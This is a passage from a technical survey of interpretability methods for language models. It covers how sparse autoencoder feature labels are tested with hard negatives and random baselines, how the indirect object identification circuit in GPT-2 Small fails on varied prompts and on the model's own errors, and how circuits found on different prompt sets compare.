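Detection and fuzzing, as Paulo and colleagues use them, include activating passages of every strength, so they can expose labels that are too narrow. They are weaker against labels that are too broad, because the non-activating passages are chosen at random. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Exposing the broad label requires passages with "stop" in other phrases. If one passage in a thousand contains such a phrase, there is a 90% chance that a random sample of 100 passages will include none of them.

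Researchers therefore look for hard negatives, passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the unit, such as "The bus will stop here." In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi select them by their similarity to activating sentences. They report that automatic labels are often too broad and often don't account for features with several meanings, and that hard negatives reveal biases that existing tests miss. They also improved the labels with an explainer that describes a feature in several components and repeatedly revises the description.

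A score on hard negatives shows whether a label separates activating text from similar text that doesn't activate, which random passages rarely test. It doesn't measure how often the label will be wrong on ordinary text, because someone picked the difficult cases on purpose.

The choice of contrast matters most for abstract labels. To find features for reasoning, researchers often compare activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. But reasoning tends to come with stock phrases such as "let us" and "therefore". According to *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), a sparse feature can respond to those phrases instead, because they vary less than the ways of expressing the reasoning itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, another version of the work, describes altered reasoning texts that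 suppress the feature's activation. In a small experiment, steering the model with such features hardly changed its benchmark results. The useful hard negatives here are texts with the stock phrases but no reasoning, and reasoning without the phrases.

### When the feature is at fault

A label can also score badly because the feature itself is flawed. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that the usual scores don't separate bad labels from bad features, and proposes scoring features without writing labels. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep the labels but use three explainers to write them and three metrics to score them, then let people examine disagreements. Their categories distinguish labels that miss a pattern from features that have no pattern. They warn that explainers may agree because they share a bias. This is especially likely if all the explainers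 see the same top examples.

Tian and colleagues looked for low sensitivity, where a feature fails to activate on text similar to the text that activates it. For example, a feature for harmful requests may activate on some of them but not on others that look the same to a person. You can't detect this from the activating examples, because they include only inputs on which the feature activated.

To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating passages, asked for ten new ones like them, and counted how many activated the feature. They left out the label because they had found that including it made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting the results, they suspected that some labels were too general.

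Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were suitable, the researchers took 62 that had failed to activate features with high label scores, mixed them with other passages, and rated them all without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the features.

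Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with a million. Earlier work on feature absorption suggests one reason for the drop. A larger SAE may have a separate feature for algebra, and its general mathematics feature may then stay inactive on algebra. Someone who read only the general feature's activating examples would label it "mathematics" and not notice that it misses algebra.

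Tian and colleagues showed the language model 15 passages, ten of which were top-activating examples, so the new passages it wrote mostly imitate a feature's strongest theme. The feature could be less sensitive to its weaker themes.

### Random networks and shared labels

Even an accurate label doesn't show that a model has learned anything. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that in 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got label scores similar to those for trained transformers. One plausible explanation is that even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "stop". A label for that feature would be correct, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

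Paulo and colleagues ran the opposite comparison, with a trained transformer and a random SAE. Labels for the random SAE's features scored about 0.55, close to the 0.51 that random labels scored, so the scores distinguish a trained SAE from this random one. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found random baselines that were competitive with a fully trained SAE on four metrics. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the score of a suitable random baseline.

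A label can also be accurate without identifying a particular feature. McCann examined labels that people had written for 722 features in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

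These figures probably overstate how often labels coincide across a whole SAE. Marks and colleagues studied verb agreement, among other behaviours, and a circuit that chooses between "is" and "are" will contain many features for plural nouns. McCann also expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much as human ones, but didn't test this.

Still, the shared labels hid differences between the features. The annotators' notes describe some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra or in scientific text, and a researcher who keeps only the label loses that information. McCann suggests testing a label against similar features. If features A and B often activate together, the scorer should use A's label to tell texts that activate only A from texts that activate only B. "Plural nouns" would do no better than chance if it described both features. The texts that activate only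 B are also hard negatives, chosen by the behaviour of another feature instead of by their wording.

### Labels based on outputs

Some features are hard to label from any set of inputs. EleutherAI describes one in the small language model Pythia that activates on an apparently random mix of punctuation and words such as prepositions and conjunctions. Llama, which was asked to explain the feature, found no pattern in these inputs. EleutherAI then gave it a list of the tokens that the feature makes Pythia more likely to produce next, which included "her", "she" and "herself". The feature promotes female pronouns and activates in places where one might follow.

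Researchers can compute such a list without choosing any examples. When a feature activates, the SAE adds the feature's direction d to the model's activations. At the end of the model, each token t in the vocabulary has its own vector uₜ, which the model uses to work out how likely that token is to come next. The feature's direct effect on the token is roughly

score(t) = d · uₜ

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed adding this kind of output information to automatic labels. This information can show what a feature does even if its activating examples have nothing obvious in common.

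The method works for only some features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted a feature as having a clear meaning if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and stood out from the rest of the vocabulary. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified, though the share depends on the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none qualified in the first layers and more than half did in the last. Early features often respond to input tokens and affect the output only through later layers, which the formula leaves out. Others influence what the next layer attends to, and may not favour any particular token.

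Paulo and colleagues tested output-based labels by boosting a feature while the model wrote a few words, then measuring how much more likely a scorer judged the label to be. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern. A researcher who discarded features with poor input-based labels would have discarded this one.

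Liu and Deng checked their output tokens by removing features from the model. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, removing a feature with a clear meaning changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison feature of the same size. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. But they removed each feature only on the prompt that activated it most, so its effect on ordinary prompts may be smaller. Paulo and colleagues drew their prompts evenly from five levels of activation, which better shows what a feature does when it activates only moderately.

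## What the standard prompts for one well-known circuit leave out

One of the most closely studied circuits found with templated prompts helps GPT-2 Small complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because "Mary" is the indirect object. Several groups have since tested the circuit on other prompts and looked at individual prompts instead of averages.

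### The task and the proposed algorithm

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose IOI partly because a simple algorithm solves it:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The prompts came from 15 templates, with either name first, and were filled in with names, places and objects from short lists. The measure of performance was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score on 99.3% of the prompts.

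Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output. They replaced the activations of one attention head at a time with its activations on a prompt with three different names, in which no name repeats, and looked for a drop in the logit difference. They arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in which three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They look back to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before.
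- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John".
- Name mover heads look back at the names from the end of the prompt and copy "Mary" to the output.

Induction heads also detect the repetition, with help from previous token heads. Backup name movers take over if someone ablates the main ones, and negative name movers make the right answer less likely.

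Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions in the prompt, such as the second "John" for the duplicate token heads. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when everything else was replaced by averages over the three-name prompts.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it was, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce performance equally. For most sets of heads it did, but a targeted search found sets for which the results differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. They reported this gap, along with several components they didn't understand.

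### What the prompts had in common

All 15 templates join the two names with "and". Patching reveals only what differs between prompts, so the experiments couldn't show whether "and" mattered.

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about that name's position. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. They expected the position signal to depend mainly on the distance between the two "Johns", but left the question open. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found SAE features that respond to a repeated name depending on whether it first appeared before or after "and".

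To test this without the SAE, they patched in activations from altered prompts at the second "John". The first set of prompts had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the subject on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, compared with zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The circuit therefore relies heavily on a word that the original prompts never varied.

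The narrow prompts also led to a name that was too narrow. Wang and colleagues called two heads negative name movers because, on IOI prompts, they lower the score of the names they attend to. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary web text and found that when earlier layers are about to repeat a word from the text, name or not, the head makes that word less likely. It helps stop the model from completing "All's fair in love and" with "love", for example. This behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. The original name was accurate for the IOI prompts, but a researcher who took it literally would not have expected the head to do anything in a text without names.

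### When both names repeat

If someone adds the sentence "Mary had a good day" just before John hands over the drink, both names occur twice, so the algorithm's second step discards both and leaves no answer. Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full model, which chose the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model chose the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. Finding this predicted weakness is evidence for the algorithm, but the model still chose the right name on 77% of the prompts, which the algorithm can't explain.

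In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on these prompts, which Wang and colleagues had not done. This is a transfer test, which evaluates a circuit on different prompts from the ones used to find it. They generated 200 prompts with "Mary was happy" added and 200 with "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench" added. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

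| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Mary once) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model performs worse as "Mary" repeats, but the circuit's performance hardly changes. If the circuit carried out the three steps, it should have failed on both variants. Instead, it did better than the model it is supposed to explain. A score of 1 would mean the circuit matched the model perfectly, so 2.586 is a worse result than 0.895.

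Nainani and colleagues traced the cause to the ablation and called it "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. In the full model, the duplicate token heads detect both the second "Mary" and the second "John". But the circuit includes these heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts. When researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, they erase the signal that "Mary" has repeated. The circuit then detects only the repeated "John", so it suppresses "John" and answers "Mary".

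The effect is visible in individual heads. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The original prompts contain no second "Mary", so a researcher could run millions of them without noticing this difference.

The type of ablation can mislead researchers even on ordinary prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares known circuits with altered versions of the same size. On IOI, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 33.9% of comparisons under mean ablation, but in only 3.9% under zero ablation. Neither type is always safer, since zero ablation also caused large misrankings on two other tasks.

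Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the two variants, using the same method as Wang and colleagues, and found all 26 heads from the original circuit. No other head had a large enough effect to add. The new circuits have 120 and 130 edges, compared with 110 in the original, and the extra edges carry information from the additional "Marys" to the heads that detect repetition. The original edges therefore make up 92% of one new circuit and 85% of the other.

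Those percentages are high partly because Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one. The reuse of heads is stronger evidence, because they measured the effect of every head in the model. The new circuits aren't exact either, with faithfulness scores of about 0.77 and 0.78. They are a large improvement for the prompts with three "Marys" but only a slight one for those with two, where the old circuit overshoots the model's logit difference by 0.60 and the new one undershoots it by 0.50.

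The list of heads thus held up much better than the algorithm. When both names repeat, the model must choose between them in some way that the algorithm's three steps don't include. The choice depends partly on word order. The model does better when the right name comes first, and one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

### Prompts on which the circuit does worst

The circuit can also fail on prompts from the original templates. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which the outputs of the circuit and the model differ most. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

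D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token in its vocabulary, q₁ is the probability the circuit gives to it, and so on for every token. If the two agree completely, D is 0. If the model is certain of one token, D = 0.59 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of 55%, and D = 8.83 means about 1 in 7,000.

These are the average and the maximum over a million pairs of prompts. In each pair, the circuit ran on one prompt, and the activations outside the circuit came from the other, which had different names but the same place and object. In 99% of pairs D was below 2.49, and the maximum was more than 15 standard deviations above the average. One of the worst prompts described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model correctly favoured "Stephen", but the circuit made "Jacob"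 nearly 700 times as likely as any other token.

When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the place and object differ too, the average D rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. The circuit now often ranked "them" or "the" above every name. This test is harsher than the one the circuit's discoverers used, but it is defensible because the three-step algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object.

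Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They got this idea from reading a top-ten list, so it needs the same caution as a label written from top-activating examples. In the harsher test, four of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss and two a necklace, but the other four involved a basketball. Five of the ten also took their replacement activations from the same prompt, about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. The researchers also grouped all the prompts by object and found that "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly, though some other objects did too. Their prompts contained only eight object words, which is too few to tell whether romance is the cause.

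A circuit for a different task, completing a span of years, had a maximum D of only 0.60 when the prompts in each pair were matched, so this kind of test does not always produce large worst-case failures.

Finding rare failures takes many prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a researcher needs about 31,000 prompts to estimate, with 99.9% confidence and a small margin, a level that at least 99.9% of prompts stay below.

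The object also affects the full model. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 Small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. They counted a failure whenever the model's first word wasn't the right name, which is a stricter test than whether it prefers the right name to the other one. The model failed on 93.3% of prompts about "the keys" and 7.5% of the others. One SAE feature, labelled as related to cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Removing that feature lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is evidence against the explanation that the model failed because it confused two kinds of key. In four repetitions with new random prompts, "the keys" still caused most of the failures, but the top-ranked feature was never the one from the first run.

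### The model's own mistakes

The three-step algorithm always gives the right answer on standard IOI prompts, but GPT-2 Small doesn't. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 prompts and found that the model preferred the wrong name on 884. At that rate, 20 random prompts contain no error 84% of the time, and a researcher needs about 340 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Some researchers also remove errors on purpose. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses only IOI prompts that the model answered correctly.

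Zhang and colleagues asked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. They compared each circuit's choice with the model's, not with the right answer, and counted agreement separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They tested the circuit from Wang and colleagues and three found by algorithms. ACDC removes connections one at a time when doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. Resample ablation replaces activations with those from one other prompt instead of an average.

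| Circuit | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Agreement when the model is right / wrong, mean ablation | Agreement when the model is right / wrong, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 97.3% / 11.8% | 91.5% / 24.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | 1.486 | 98.3% / 11.4% | 93.7% / 17.6% |

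Under mean ablation, the circuits match 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. They answer correctly on most prompts that the model gets wrong.

Overall agreement would not show this. A rule that always picked the name that occurs once would match the model on 99.1% of prompts, even though it contains no information about the model and would reproduce none of its errors. The circuit from Wang and colleagues would match the model on about 98.8%.

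Error agreement alone can also mislead. The test allows only two answers, so random guessing would reproduce half the model's errors. The figures under resample ablation are higher partly because the circuits make more mistakes overall, including on prompts the model gets right.

### Why rarity is only part of the cause

One possible reason circuits don't reproduce the model's errors is that the model makes so few on the prompts used to find them. The three algorithms searched for circuits on 13,000 IOI prompts, of which the model got only 135 wrong. The search aimed to match the model's full output on every prompt, including those 135, but a circuit could fail to reproduce the errors with almost no effect on its overall match.

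Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the weights. When errors counted for half of the total in an ACDC search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, so their rarity does matter. But agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over 100,000 prompts, this change would reproduce about 245 more errors but lose about 7,600 correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts had a similar effect, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct prompts.

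They also studied tasks on which errors are common. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the questions used for the search wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones, a gap that the rarity of errors can't explain.

Another possible explanation is that the model tends to prefer its wrong answers only narrowly, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly by almost the same margin. This removed the gap for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge. A circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with similar margins.

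On IOI, narrow margins between the two names explain much less. Under mean ablation, the circuit from Wang and colleagues gave the same answer as the full model on 94.9% of the paired correct prompts but only 14.8% of the errors. If small inaccuracies in the circuit were the main problem, they should have reversed close correct answers about as often as errors. The circuit consistently favours the right name, which suggests that it lacks something that pushes the full model towards the wrong one.

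### Restoring the missing heads

To find what was missing, Zhang and colleagues started from the 26-head circuit and considered 3,574 additions, each one attention head at one position in the prompt. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested these by restoring them. An addition scored higher if it helped the circuit reproduce errors, and lower if it enlarged the circuit or reduced agreement on correct prompts by more than half a percentage point. They chose 63 additions and tested the resulting circuit on 26,000 prompts that they had not used in the search.

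The model got 225 of these prompts wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of those errors (14.2%), and the extended circuit reproduced 169 (75.1%), an increase of 137. On the prompts the model got right, the extended circuit matched the model 98.93% of the time, down from 99.34% for the original. Because the model got far more prompts right than wrong, that small drop amounts to 106 prompts.

Two comparisons show that the choice of heads mattered. Adding random sets of heads with the same size and structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues instead raised the repeated name's score in the original circuit until it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit, they reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The improvement also held under resample ablation, where agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and also rose on correct prompts.

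The restored heads brought in information that the algorithm ignores. On "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". In the extended circuit, information about the object ("bone") changes the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so the name movers attend more to the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object's position with what the heads would have read from "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. This means that much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

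Five heads in the first layer also contribute to the errors. They change how the model represents the right name, "Sara", which makes the name harder for the name movers to retrieve. Patching this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Wang and colleagues had used objects and places only to fill gaps in their templates, and averaging over prompts removed most of the differences between objects. The new experiments show that the object can determine the answer, but they don't show which property of a bone makes "Courtney" more likely. They also trace only the errors that the extended circuit reproduces, leaving another 56 unexplained even though the 63 additions made the circuit more than three times as large.

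## Whether different prompts reveal different mechanisms

The IOI experiments tested whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt works on others, but not whether a model has a single mechanism for a task. GPT-2 Small might use one mechanism for prompts about two people and another for prompts about three. A researcher who searched for a circuit on both kinds together would still get one circuit, which would describe neither mechanism accurately.

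### How averaging produces a single circuit

Most automated circuit discovery methods give every edge in the computation graph an attribution score on each prompt, which estimates how much ablating that edge would change the output. They then average each edge's scores over the dataset, rank the edges, and add them to the circuit in order until it reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this procedure returns exactly one circuit per dataset, because no step checks whether the model processes all the prompts the same way.

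Averaging edge scores across prompts combines common mechanisms in one circuit and tends to drop rare ones. Suppose half the prompts rely on edge A and the other half on edge B, and each edge scores 1 on the prompts that rely on it and 0 on the rest. Both edges average 0.5, so both enter the circuit ahead of an edge that scores 0.4 on every prompt. If only 5% of the prompts rely on edge B, its average is 0.05, and it ranks below any edge that scores 0.06 on every prompt.

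Rai and colleagues demonstrated the blending with two tasks, addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads where several objects are ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and has to say what a given box contains. They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges each time.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
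|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits barely work on each other's task, and the negative score means the addition circuit does worse on entity binding than a model with everything ablated. But the circuit from the mixed prompts does at least as well on both tasks as the single-task circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed-prompt circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

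Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is as faithful on addition as the addition circuit itself. Many of the addition circuit's edges therefore seem dispensable. The two single-task circuits also share more than a quarter of their edges, although neither can perform the other's task.

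### Variants of the same task

Researchers wouldn't deliberately look for one circuit that handles both addition and entity binding, so Rai and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters) while keeping the rule that determines the answer. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then tested each circuit on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the noise, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

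| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs come from GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Either circuit works for both variants in fewer than a third of the pairs. That fraction mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of them. In sequence completion, where the model continues a sequence it has already seen once, either circuit works for both variants in every pair.

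Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, Rai and colleagues varied the position of the object that the prompt asks about. The circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about the first object but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Other failures in the table may be much smaller, since any shortfall that exceeded the noise counted as a failure. The noise estimate covers random variation in the test prompts but not in the search for the circuit. A second search on the same variant might have produced a circuit with somewhat different scores, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with the variant.

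### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups that seem to use the same mechanism, then finding a circuit for each group. The method for finding circuits stays the same. They call the approach data-driven circuit discovery, and their version of the sorting step works as follows:

1. Compute every edge's attribution score on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
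3. Compress these marks, which cover about ten thousand edges in GPT-2 Small and a million in Llama 3.1 8B, to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.

Circuits found on random splits of a dataset can also differ from one another, so the researchers compared their groups with the same number of random groups.

The method clearly beat random grouping on mixtures of different tasks. Each of its groups contained prompts from only one task, and the group's circuit worked on that task and scored near zero on almost everything else. Random groups contained both tasks and produced circuits that worked on both. But this was an easy test, because indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and repeated sequences look so different that sorting them by wording would probably have worked as well.

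Within a task, the clustering did best on the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts were in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For four of the seven pairs, different groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced a visible boundary for two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, the clustering didn't consistently find more structure than random grouping.

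Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many groups to make within each task, because the automatic criterion produced too many. Someone with a new dataset wouldn't know the right number. They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which researchers still have to test. The method also depends on accurate attribution scores for single prompts, and those scores are noisy.

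### Different circuits that compute the same thing

Circuits found with different prompts can look different even if the model processes those prompts identically. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. They drew the words from four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed all the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

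They compared circuits using the Jaccard index (intersection over union) of their edges. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average index was 0.366 for different bands and 0.385 for the same band. Low-frequency circuits were also larger in all but the smallest model. From these results alone, a researcher could have reported that Pythia has special circuits for rare words.

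But the 0.385 shows that most of the difference between circuits is unrelated to word frequency. Even when Makou and colleagues repeated the search on new prompts from the same band, they got a substantially different set of edges. The circuits were nevertheless interchangeable, since their accuracy on prompts from another run was between 99% and 102% of their accuracy on their own prompts.

Circuits also lost only two or three percentage points of accuracy on average when transferred between conditions. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy, except in the smallest model, for which the estimate was too unstable to use. These shared edges include the well-known copying mechanism in which previous token heads work with induction heads.

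Makou and colleagues also started from the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. They calculated

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition)

The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 means the edges helped equally with every kind of word and a score close to 0 means they helped only with their own kind. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 on the others.

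This result is weaker evidence than the transfer of whole circuits, because the added edges probably include some that other conditions share, which would make high transfer more likely. The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the gain from adding them equals the whole gap between the common edges and the complete circuit.

In another test, they replaced the model's activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt in a different band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, just as it did for two prompts from the same band. However, for three of the five models, the reported results come from the last layer, where the activations almost completely determine the output regardless of how the model computed them.

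To check whether the tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or look up an answer it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads damaged only copying and ablating the other blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the model used different parts for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly, whereas circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and a transfer efficiency of −0.056, so edges specific to one rule were useless for the other.

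The control shows that the procedure can detect cleanly separated mechanisms. Mechanisms in a large language model may share most of their parts, which would make them harder to tell apart. ACDC also made one decision about each edge for the whole prompt, so it could not distinguish two mechanisms that used the same edges at different words. The tests could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller study of verb agreement also found broad transfer, though one of the five models kept a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points.

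These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Changing the words in a fixed pattern is different from changing the pattern itself, and copying resembles the sequence-completion task, where all nine of their pairs transferred in both directions.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that solve IOI on the same prompts. The search for the second penalized reusing edges from the first. The subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Each chose the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. Low overlap therefore can't establish that a model uses different mechanisms for two sets of prompts, since it can occur with a single set.

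The paper concludes that models contain many distinct mechanisms for one task, but its figures leave room for doubt about how independent those mechanisms are. Removing the first subgraph leaves 93% of the second in place, along with the rest of the model, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below guessing. If the intact model used the second subgraph as a separate route, accuracy should have fallen less. The search may have found a set of edges that can do the task in isolation but doesn't do it in the full model.

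### Keeping edges or whole components

Whether a circuit transfers also depends on which edges researchers leave intact when they test it. A strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected. A looser and more common test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit, so information can also flow along edges the search rejected.

Makou and colleagues tried both tests on the edges common to all five of their conditions. In the largest model, accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.85 higher under the looser test. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost complete, and two circuits can appear to transfer because the looser test restores the edges that distinguish them.

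### How much a circuit varies by chance

Repeated searches on similar prompts give different results partly for statistical reasons. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's average score as an estimate from a sample. They first measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 Small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP, a fast approximation, it was often larger than the average. When scores vary this much, changing a few prompts can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

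The researchers then repeated the whole search on resampled data, using EAP-IG on three models. When they drew prompts from the original dataset with replacement, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for new datasets from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing appeared to change the circuits less than resampling the original data did, but the averages don't cover the same tasks because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

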